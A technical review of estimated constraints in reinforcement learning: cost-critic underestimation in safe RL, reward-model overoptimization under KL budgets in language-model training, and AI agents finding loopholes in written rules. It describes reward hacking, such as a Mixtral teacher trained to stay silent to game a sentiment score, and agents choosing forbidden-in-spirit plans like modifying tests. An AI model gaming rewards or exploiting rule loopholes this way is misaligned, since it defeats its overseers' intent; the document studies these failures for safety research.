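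The other route starts with the search for reward. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that an unsafe action with a high reward looks attractive if the critic underestimates its cost. Suppose λ is 1, a safe action has a reward of 1 and no cost, and a risky action has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4. The correct scores, reward minus cost, are 1 and −1, so the policy should choose the safe action. If the only error is in the risky action's cost, and it is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the policy chooses the risky action 9% of the time. In those cases the cost estimate is too low by 2.7 on average.

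Underestimates then spread from one state to another through *bootstrapping*. The learning program trains the critic toward a target equal to the cost just observed plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next step, without waiting for the episode to end, so an estimate that is too low in one state lowers the targets for all the states that lead to it. If selection lowers the next step's estimate by b at every update, the error builds up to bγ/(1 − γ), which is 99b when γ = 0.99. A bias of 0.05 per step can become an error of about 5. This is a worst case, since it assumes the same bias everywhere and no correction from new data. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes overestimation of reward, the opposite bias, to uncertainty in the same kind of target, and shows that lowering the targets according to their uncertainty is enough to control it.

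New data correct some underestimates. When an agent takes an action whose cost was underestimated, it incurs the true cost, and the critic learns from it. This correction comes only after the agent has entered the hazard, which may explain why violations are so common during training. Overestimates can last longer because the agent avoids the actions they apply to.

### Comparing the critic with measured costs

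Wu and colleagues tested whether the critic underestimates cost in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method. Periodically during training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they present, the estimates were far too low and the policy often exceeded the limit.

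Their remedy is to train several cost critics with different initial weights on the same data, and to replace the single estimate with an *upper confidence bound*:

mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation.

This margin grows where the critics disagree, much like the ellipsoidal margin for linear programs. With k = 2, the bound was usually above the measured cost on the same two tasks, and the policies kept to the limit better.

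The margin also rules out policies whose true cost is within the limit, so a large k reduces the reward. To limit this loss, Wu and colleagues also replaced λ in the policy update with max(0, λ + c(Ĉ − d)), where c is a constant. The penalty then rises as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls as soon as it drops below. This keeps the policy in one region for longer, so more data accumulate there, the critics' estimates converge, and the margin shrinks. The combined method, CAL, needed a k of only 0.5 on most tasks. It earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples.

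The critics' estimates can also agree and all be wrong. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' estimates, so that one low estimate can't make an action look safe. If the errors were independent and symmetric, all four would be too low only one time in 16, but shared data make this more likely. On a task where costs were rare, even the upper bound was no higher than the measured cost early in training.

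Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, with 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The policy, which could be updated only once a week, placed bids to maximize the advertisers' total payments while giving each advertiser at least a target return on its spending. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 units of payment with a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 96 units and 19.5% for the next-best method.

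This shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but it is weak evidence about underestimation. The constraint is a required minimum that every campaign fails at first and can meet only as sales come in. In the third week, one method brought in no payments and still had a violation rate of 22.6%. So a violation can mean that the policy bid too little, and the rates don't show how many violations resulted from errors in the critic.

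### Raising the estimate near known hazards

Gao and colleagues looked for the same bias in two on-policy methods, PID Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO). PID Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method with a faster-reacting multiplier. CPO changes the policy in small steps, each calculated to keep the predicted cost within the limit. They compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both methods in several environments. Underestimation can therefore occur without reusing old data, though reuse may make it worse.

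Their correction, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent enters a state similar to the stored ones, the program adds an "intrinsic" cost to the critic's target. The size of this intrinsic cost depends on how close the ten most similar stored states are. The program also compares the critic's estimates with costs measured along recent episodes, and raises the intrinsic cost if the estimates are too low or lowers it if they are too high. The intrinsic cost shrinks toward zero during training.

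Gao and colleagues plot average costs as training curves against a limit of 25 and give no violation counts. On four simulated robots with a speed limit, they report no violations with MICE at any point in training. Without it, PID Lagrangian exceeded the limit on two of them. CPO exceeded the limit on a task that involves driving a car to goals among hazards, and MICE reduced the cost there. Rewards were similar or better in most comparisons between policies that met the limit. The critic's error moved close to zero, and MICE corrected it more accurately than taking the higher of two critics' estimates.

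Fewer violations under MICE don't prove that the critic's bias caused the original violations. MICE requires the real cost plus the intrinsic cost to stay below d, so the intrinsic cost acts partly as a margin, which would reduce violations even if the critic were unbiased. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. So the benefit depends on adding the cost near hazards rather than everywhere. That could be because the critic's estimates were too low there, or because a penalty near hazards keeps the agent away from them.

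### Learning from a fixed dataset

An *offline* method learns from a fixed dataset and never tries out its policy during training, so it cannot compare measured episode costs with the limit or collect new data to correct an underestimate. It can also choose actions that rarely appear in the data.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced DRCORL in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. It combines an upper confidence bound on cost with a penalty for moving away from the behaviour in the data. This penalty acts as a soft validity domain. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced FASP in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*. It uses a generative model to produce examples of actions that are unsafe or unlike the data, then trains the cost critics to give them high costs and the reward critics to give them low rewards.

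The table shows each paper's results averaged over its tasks. A reward of 1 is roughly the best in the dataset, and a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

| Method | Tao: reward | Tao: cost | Tao: tasks within limit | Guo: reward | Guo: cost | Guo: tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data | 0.57 | 4.11 | 0 of 9 | 0.88 | 10.2 | 0 of 4 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.76 | 8.35 | 0 of 9 | 0.92 | 21.8 | 1 of 4 |
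| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.74 | 1.11 | 5 of 9 | 0.58 | 3.2 | 0 of 4 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 2.70 | 5 of 9 | 0.09 | 3.9 | 3 of 4 |
| FASP | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9 of 9 | – | – | – |
| DRCORL | – | – | – | 0.79 | 0.5 | 4 of 4 |

BCQ-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to an offline method that keeps to actions like those in the data. It earned the highest average reward in both papers but met the limit on only one of 13 tasks. CPQ, which treats actions outside the data as unsafe, lost most of the reward and still did not reliably meet the limit. The two new methods met the limit on every task and kept most of the reward.

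The comparisons are less reliable than they appear from the averages, because CPQ's results differ sharply between the papers. On a task that limits the speed of a one-legged hopping robot, its cost was 15.3 times the limit in one paper and zero in the other. On a similar task with a running robot, its cost was 0.71 times the limit in the first paper and 14.7 times in the second. Whether a method looks safe can evidently depend on tuning or set-up.

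Tao and colleagues also measured how much caution reduces reward. Their method labels an action as unsafe if a violation follows within a certain number of steps. On a task with a four-legged robot, looking one step ahead gave a reward of 1.21 and a cost of 2.66. Looking 14 steps ahead gave a reward of 0.83 and a cost of 0.07, and looking 32 steps ahead gave zero for both.

### Other causes of violations

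A policy can exceed its cost limit even if the cost estimates are exact. Suppose reward pushes the policy's cost up at a rate of 1 and the multiplier λ pushes it down at a rate of λ, while λ itself changes at a rate equal to the cost minus the limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so by the time the cost is back at the limit, λ is too high and the cost keeps falling. The same then happens in reverse. In this model the swings never die out, and the cost is above the limit half the time.

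*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identified such oscillation and overshoot as a cause of violations during training. Its PID method adjusts the multiplier according to the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, as well as the accumulated excess. In the simple model, responding to the current excess is enough to make the oscillation die out. The constant c in CAL has the same effect.

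Several results confirm that the multiplier matters. In tests on the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a Lagrangian method entered the "Strongly Unsafe" range less often with PID control. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduced oscillation further by changing only the multiplier's update. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), oscillation tends to get worse when a neural network sets a separate multiplier for each state.

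Wu and colleagues separated the two causes by removing one part of CAL at a time. Without the stabilizing term (c = 0), performance oscillated severely and the policies met the limit less well. Violations became much more frequent when they kept that term but removed the upper confidence bound (k = 0), and on two tasks the method never arrived at a policy within the limit. So a slow multiplier can't account for all the violations. But this test has the same weakness as the one for MICE, because any margin lowers the cost, whether or not the critic is biased.

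The results for CPO suggest that the multiplier is not the only cause. CPO recalculates its penalty at every step, so it has no slowly changing multiplier to overshoot. Its critic still underestimated costs, and its violations fell when Gao and colleagues added their correction. However, CPO relies on a linear approximation of how the cost will change, which can also cause violations.

Exploration is another possible cause, since an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn about them. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) tested its effect with a method called COX-Q. Its critics predict the whole range of possible future costs, and on some tasks the method discards the lowest predictions to counter underestimation. When the estimated cost is over the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions that should not raise the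 cost or lower the reward. It also shortens any exploratory step that would take the cost over the limit.

The researchers tested COX-Q in a driving simulator, with 2,000 test drives in each of three scenarios: overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. One of the other methods, ORAC, used the same type of critics as COX-Q but explored without controlling the cost. The table shows totals across the three scenarios.

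| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Timeouts in test drives | Collisions and off-road events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian (on-policy) | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC with COX-Q's critics | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

With the same type of critics, controlled exploration cut unsafe events in training by 57% but collisions in testing by only 8%. Exploration therefore seems to cause many of the violations in training and few of those in testing. Each method had only one training run, so the 8% difference could be due to chance. CAL, which uses pessimistic cost estimates, had the fewest unsafe events in training.

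In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, changing the exploration method made little difference by contrast, partly because reward and cost conflicted in under 10% of the first 200,000 steps. The critics underestimated costs early in training, which was also when the policies broke the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, not exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. The comparison supports their conclusion about exploration, but the evidence about underestimation is mostly that it coincided with the violations, and many other things also go wrong early in training.

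A more direct test would keep the multiplier, the exploration and the limit the same, but replace the critic's estimates with costs measured by running the current policy many times from each state. If the violations disappeared, the critic's errors must have caused them. This would be slow but possible in a simulator, though none of the experiments described here did it. Wu and colleagues used measured costs only to check the critics. Gao and colleagues also used them during training to adjust the intrinsic cost, but the critic's estimates still guided the choice of actions. Both groups' results make it likely that underestimation contributes to violations, especially when an off-policy method sets its multiplier from the critic, but they don't show how much it contributes.

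### What an average limit allows

Even a policy whose true cost is within the limit can do very badly in some episodes, because the limit applies to the average. A robot with a limit of 25 per episode could spend all 1,000 steps of one episode inside a hazard, as long as it avoided hazards in the next 39. In the driving test, an unsafe event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows about one event per thousand drives if we ignore discounting. COX-Q had 23 per thousand. Li and colleagues had set the limit so low that the vehicle would exceed it throughout training.

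Some methods instead limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes. For the robot above, the worst 10% of episodes cost 250 on average, so a limit of 25 on that measure would rule the policy out. The measure is harder to estimate than the overall average because the worst episodes are rare by definition. Disagreement among critics is not a substitute for it. *BCPPO* (2026), which uses such disagreement as a signal for caution, explains that it does not measure the randomness of future outcomes. Four critics can all estimate an average cost of 25 whether every episode costs 25 or one in 40 costs 1,000.

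In nearly all these experiments, the simulator also provides the exact cost of every step, so the critic only has to predict their total. Gao and colleagues note that real costs may be noisy, and suggest storing states in memory according to their expected total cost, so that one wrong reading matters less. This averaging does not help if the readings are wrong in the same direction. A sensor that misses a third of near-collisions would make the measured cost a third too low, even averaged over 1,000 episodes, and a critic that predicted that cost perfectly would be just as wrong. The same problem arises when another trained model supplies the cost, as in some language model training.

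## Language models trained on learned reward under a KL budget

Developers have no formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer, so they often use another model to compute the reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The developer trains a *reward model* on these choices to give preferred answers higher scores, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The score is a proxy for what people would think of an answer, and it is least reliable for answers unlike the ones they compared.

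Developers therefore keep the trained model close to the *base model* it started from. They measure the distance with the KL divergence:

KL = the sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the base model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The problem is to

maximize the average score, subject to KL ≤ K,

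where K is the *KL budget*. Many developers instead subtract a penalty, β × KL, from the score. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the ideal solution has the same form in both cases: it multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential function of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Unlike the robot's cost limit, a KL budget doesn't need a critic to estimate it. The trained model and the reference model both give a probability for every answer, so the developer can average the log ratio over a sample of answers. A model that uses its whole budget is therefore at the true limit, apart from sampling error, and the usual boundary effect doesn't occur. The estimate is instead in the objective, which is a learned reward.

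But the budget limits only how far the model moves, not in which direction. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer one time in 1,000. Raising that to 50% uses about 2.8 nats of the budget, whether the answer is excellent or exploits a flaw in the reward model.

### How much reward a budget can buy

The simplest way to optimize a score is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the base model and returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers long used log n − (n − 1)/n as its exact KL divergence from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If the base model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n is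 small enough that the same answer is unlikely to come up twice.

There is also a ceiling on the reward that any method can gain. Suppose the base model's rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality limits the average reward under the trained model, for any positive number t:

t × (average reward − μ) ≤ KL + log(the base model's average of e^(t(reward − μ))).

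For a normal distribution, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most KL/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest when t = √(2·KL)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

If the gain is already at the ceiling, doubling it therefore takes at least four times the budget. Mroueh showed that the ceiling holds for any algorithm when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from best-of-n, normal reward |
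|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-n achieves the highest possible reward at each KL value, or close to it, while three common training methods achieved much less at every KL budget tested.

In practice, these gains are in the proxy reward, because that is what the method optimizes. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. With a KL budget of 8 nats, the proxy can rise by up to 5.7, of which 2.8 is true reward and the rest is the optimizer's curse. More optimization never lowers the true reward in this model, so a fall in practice must have another cause.

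### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because having people judge every answer would have been too expensive. The gold model labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized a language model against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

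With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

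The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a KL budget 44% above the best one reduces the gain by only 4%. A developer therefore needs only a rough idea of where the peak is. Finding it still requires some measure of the true reward, which the KL divergence doesn't provide.

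The best KL budget for one method isn't necessarily the best for another either. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain or loss. In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

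They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, or the extrapolation effect. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even after answers become too long. This explanation is plausible, since independent normal noise can't produce a fall, but they did not test it separately.

A flawed proxy doesn't necessarily produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n loses nothing if the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount.

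Some training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when another language model judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The results are reported by training step rather than KL, so they don't show which KL budget would have stopped training at the peak.

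### More comparisons and fresh reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the budget should depend on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, answers have independent normal rewards, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that the true gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

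Increasing the KL budget beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the ceiling on the gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to make use of a larger budget. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit on the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and raises the ceiling on the gain by 37%.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation across settings. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model, so they leave out any problems that training introduces.

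New comparisons can also come from the model's latest answers, so that the data cover the kinds of answers it now gives. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which retraining slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains from each round of retraining.

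### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

A small KL budget seems to rule out answers that the base model would almost never give. It does rule out giving them most of the time. But suppose the base model gives an answer with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, which in practice means never, and training raises this to 1%. The cost is

0.01 × log(0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.94 nats,

about the same as the bound for choosing the best of six ordinary answers. The logarithm turns an enormous change in probability into a factor of about 95, and the trained model pays that price only 1% of the time.

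Such an answer is worth the KL divergence it uses only if its score is high enough. If scores are normally distributed, an answer in the top e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the distribution scores about 14 standard deviations above the mean. Giving it 1% of the time uses 0.94 nats and raises the average score by 0.14 standard deviations, but the same 0.94 nats could raise it by up to 1.37. If the reward model instead overrates that answer by 1,000 standard deviations, the average rises by 10.

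*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this contrast in a set of theorems. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the base model.

The construction raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. The KL divergence from the base model is then 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 but only 0.0024 nats for t = 100,000. As t grows, the trained model exploits the learned reward less often but gains more each time, and otherwise behaves like the base model. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average therefore stays close to the base model's.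 Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that optimization fails to improve the true reward.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence.

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound. They proved that the best policy's true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, although the error still inflates the score.

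Independence means that a bad answer is as likely to be overrated by a given amount as a good one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems false in practice, and they give an example to show how much it matters. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all other answers. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

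To score 10 without error, an answer would have to be 10 standard deviations above average. An answer of quality 1 can reach the same score with an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations and therefore vastly more likely. So almost all the top-scoring answers are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of these answers tends to 0 as the score rises. It actually tends to 1, because answers at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest error, but it still stops rising. If the error were just as large for excellent answers, the theorem would apply and average quality would rise without limit.

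### What tests of reward models can rule out

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or parts of words) looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

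They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would use about 13.3 nats of the KL budget and raise the average score by only 0.02. The heavy-tailed construction, by contrast, has a highly overrated answer that uses little of the budget.

These tests make it less likely that a small amount of extreme cheating would work against those two models, but they can't exclude it. A sample of 16,000 texts provides almost no information about answers with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and a light-tailed score usually, but not always, means a light-tailed error.

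Light tails would not prevent ordinary overoptimization either. The gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the error and the true reward were not independent. They also suggest that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed construction by capping the score, because a cap limits how much a single answer can add to the average. But the cap may create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, where a capped reward would provide no incentive to avoid very large losses.

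### A χ² budget

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over answers y sampled from the base model π₀. The χ² divergence uses the probability ratio itself, while KL uses its logarithm. Raising an answer's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1% adds less than one nat to the KL divergence but about 3 × 10³⁹ to the χ² divergence.

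The χ² divergence also leads to a guarantee that needs neither light tails nor independence. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the base model's answers, and measure both in standard deviations:

1. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).
2. Moving from the base model to the trained one can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
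3. The remainder therefore accounts for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain in the proxy, and true reward must account for the rest.

This gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound on χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.3 for n = 16. If the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy is normal, the proxy gains 1.77 standard deviations and the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.19 standard deviations. For n = 1,000, the χ² bound is 499 and the formula no longer guarantees any gain. The true gain may still be large, but a correlation measured on ordinary answers is not enough to prove it.

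One test on language models used a larger reward model as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the best χ² penalty 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the five runs with KL, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

The choice of what to penalize made more difference in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. Small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. With a KL penalty on changes in the doses, the trained policy had a true reward of −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. Penalizing changes in the occupancy measure, which also covers the resulting glucose levels, gave −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with χ².

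The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer. They differ for an agent that takes many steps, where the occupancy measure depends on the environment as well as on the model's probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train another network to estimate the divergence, so a budget of this kind would again be an estimated constraint.

### Ensembles, thresholds and learned costs

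A developer can also train several reward models and score an answer pessimistically where they disagree, as some researchers do with cost critics. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this method in a setting modelled on the 2022 experiments. It nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the method reduced overoptimization, and combining it with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization.

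Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it, because all the models can share a mistake. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

Many rewards combine several scores, such as fluency and relevance. Ted Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which raising each score stopped improving true quality. They then used constrained reinforcement learning to keep each score from exceeding that threshold, with Lagrange multipliers setting the scores' weights. This improved results in a small dialogue task. The thresholds depended on how the scores were correlated, so they could not be set separately, and finding them required evaluations of true quality. A KL budget limits how far the model moves overall, whereas these thresholds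 limit its movement in particular directions, but the developer has to estimate them.

*Safe RLHF* (Josef Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned model for the constraint as well as for the reward. People judge separately which answers are more helpful and which are more harmful. The developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* to the harmfulness judgements, with positive costs for harmful answers. The developer then uses a Lagrangian method to train the language model to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

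Like the robot's cost critic, the cost model can underestimate the cost of harmful answers, and training can then favour those answers. The limit again applies only to the average cost.

Over three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues reduced the share of answers to their test prompts that people judged harmful from 53% to about 2.5%. They gathered new judgements in each round, including on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the cost model had data on the language model's current behaviour. A learned constraint can therefore prevent much harm, but these figures don't measure how far the cost model underestimated the harm in the answers that training favoured.

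### When the base model is only an imitation

A KL budget keeps the trained model near the base model, but developers trust the base model mainly because it imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because its training data don't rule the action out. If the trained model matches the imitator exactly, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its KL divergence from people is infinite.

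The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the human data, with more weight on shorter ones. One explanation is that people behave as observed until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever maximizes the reward. If this explanation takes Δ more bits to describe than ordinary human behaviour, its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the ordinary explanation. The data can't reduce that ratio, because both explanations make identical predictions until the event occurs.

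A trained model can wait for the unprecedented event and then act on that explanation, using at most about 0.69Δ nats of the KL budget in total. An extra 50 bits would use at most 35 nats. More human data would help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The argument is an extreme case of the extrapolation effect, because the imitator is uncertain exactly where it has no data.

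No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral generated conversations between a teacher and a student, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to matter once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the teacher learned nothing.

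With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment-rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior, but less successfully. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

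The teacher used most of its KL budget early in the conversation. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. Silence was about as common as in the shorter conversation with a budget of 10 nats, and more common with a budget of 20.

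A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do what the base model does in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence, though they did not measure this. If they are right, the trained model was within its budget relative to the base model, Mixtral, but would have exceeded the same budget relative to people. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

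As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base model, which would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of human behaviour. If one of those models is correct, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, so no finite KL budget allows the system to take it. Where the models' probabilities differ, the lowest values add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. No one has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

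## Rules given to AI agents and the nearest strategy they permit

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files and running programs. Developers and users often limit its actions with written rules, such as "do not modify the tests". A written rule works like an estimated constraint. Let g(x) be 1 if the rule's author would want to exclude plan x, and 0 otherwise, so the true constraint is g(x) ≤ 0. The author can't list every such plan, so the agent is given an estimate, ĝ(x), which is 1 if the rule as written forbids x, and 0 otherwise. A plan with g(x) = 1 and ĝ(x) = 0 is a loophole. The agent's stated goal is usually also an approximation of what its author wants, so both the objective and the constraint are estimated.

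A rule can exclude nearly all bad plans and still let the agent take one. Suppose the rule has an independent 1% chance of missing each bad plan, and the agent takes the highest-scoring plan that the rule permits. If 10 bad plans score higher than the best acceptable one, the agent takes a bad plan 9.6% of the time. With 100 such plans the figure is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. Real omissions are not independent, since the choice of a single word may determine whether the rule excludes all 1,000 plans or misses them all.

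### Edge instantiation

Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, deals with errors in the goal. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At some stage, the agent's search picks the option that scores highest on a stated goal.
2. The goal leaves out things that its author cares about, and the agent has no other reason to protect them.
3. Pushing those things to an extreme often allows a higher score.
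4. Therefore, the highest-scoring option tends to be an extreme case that the author did not mean.

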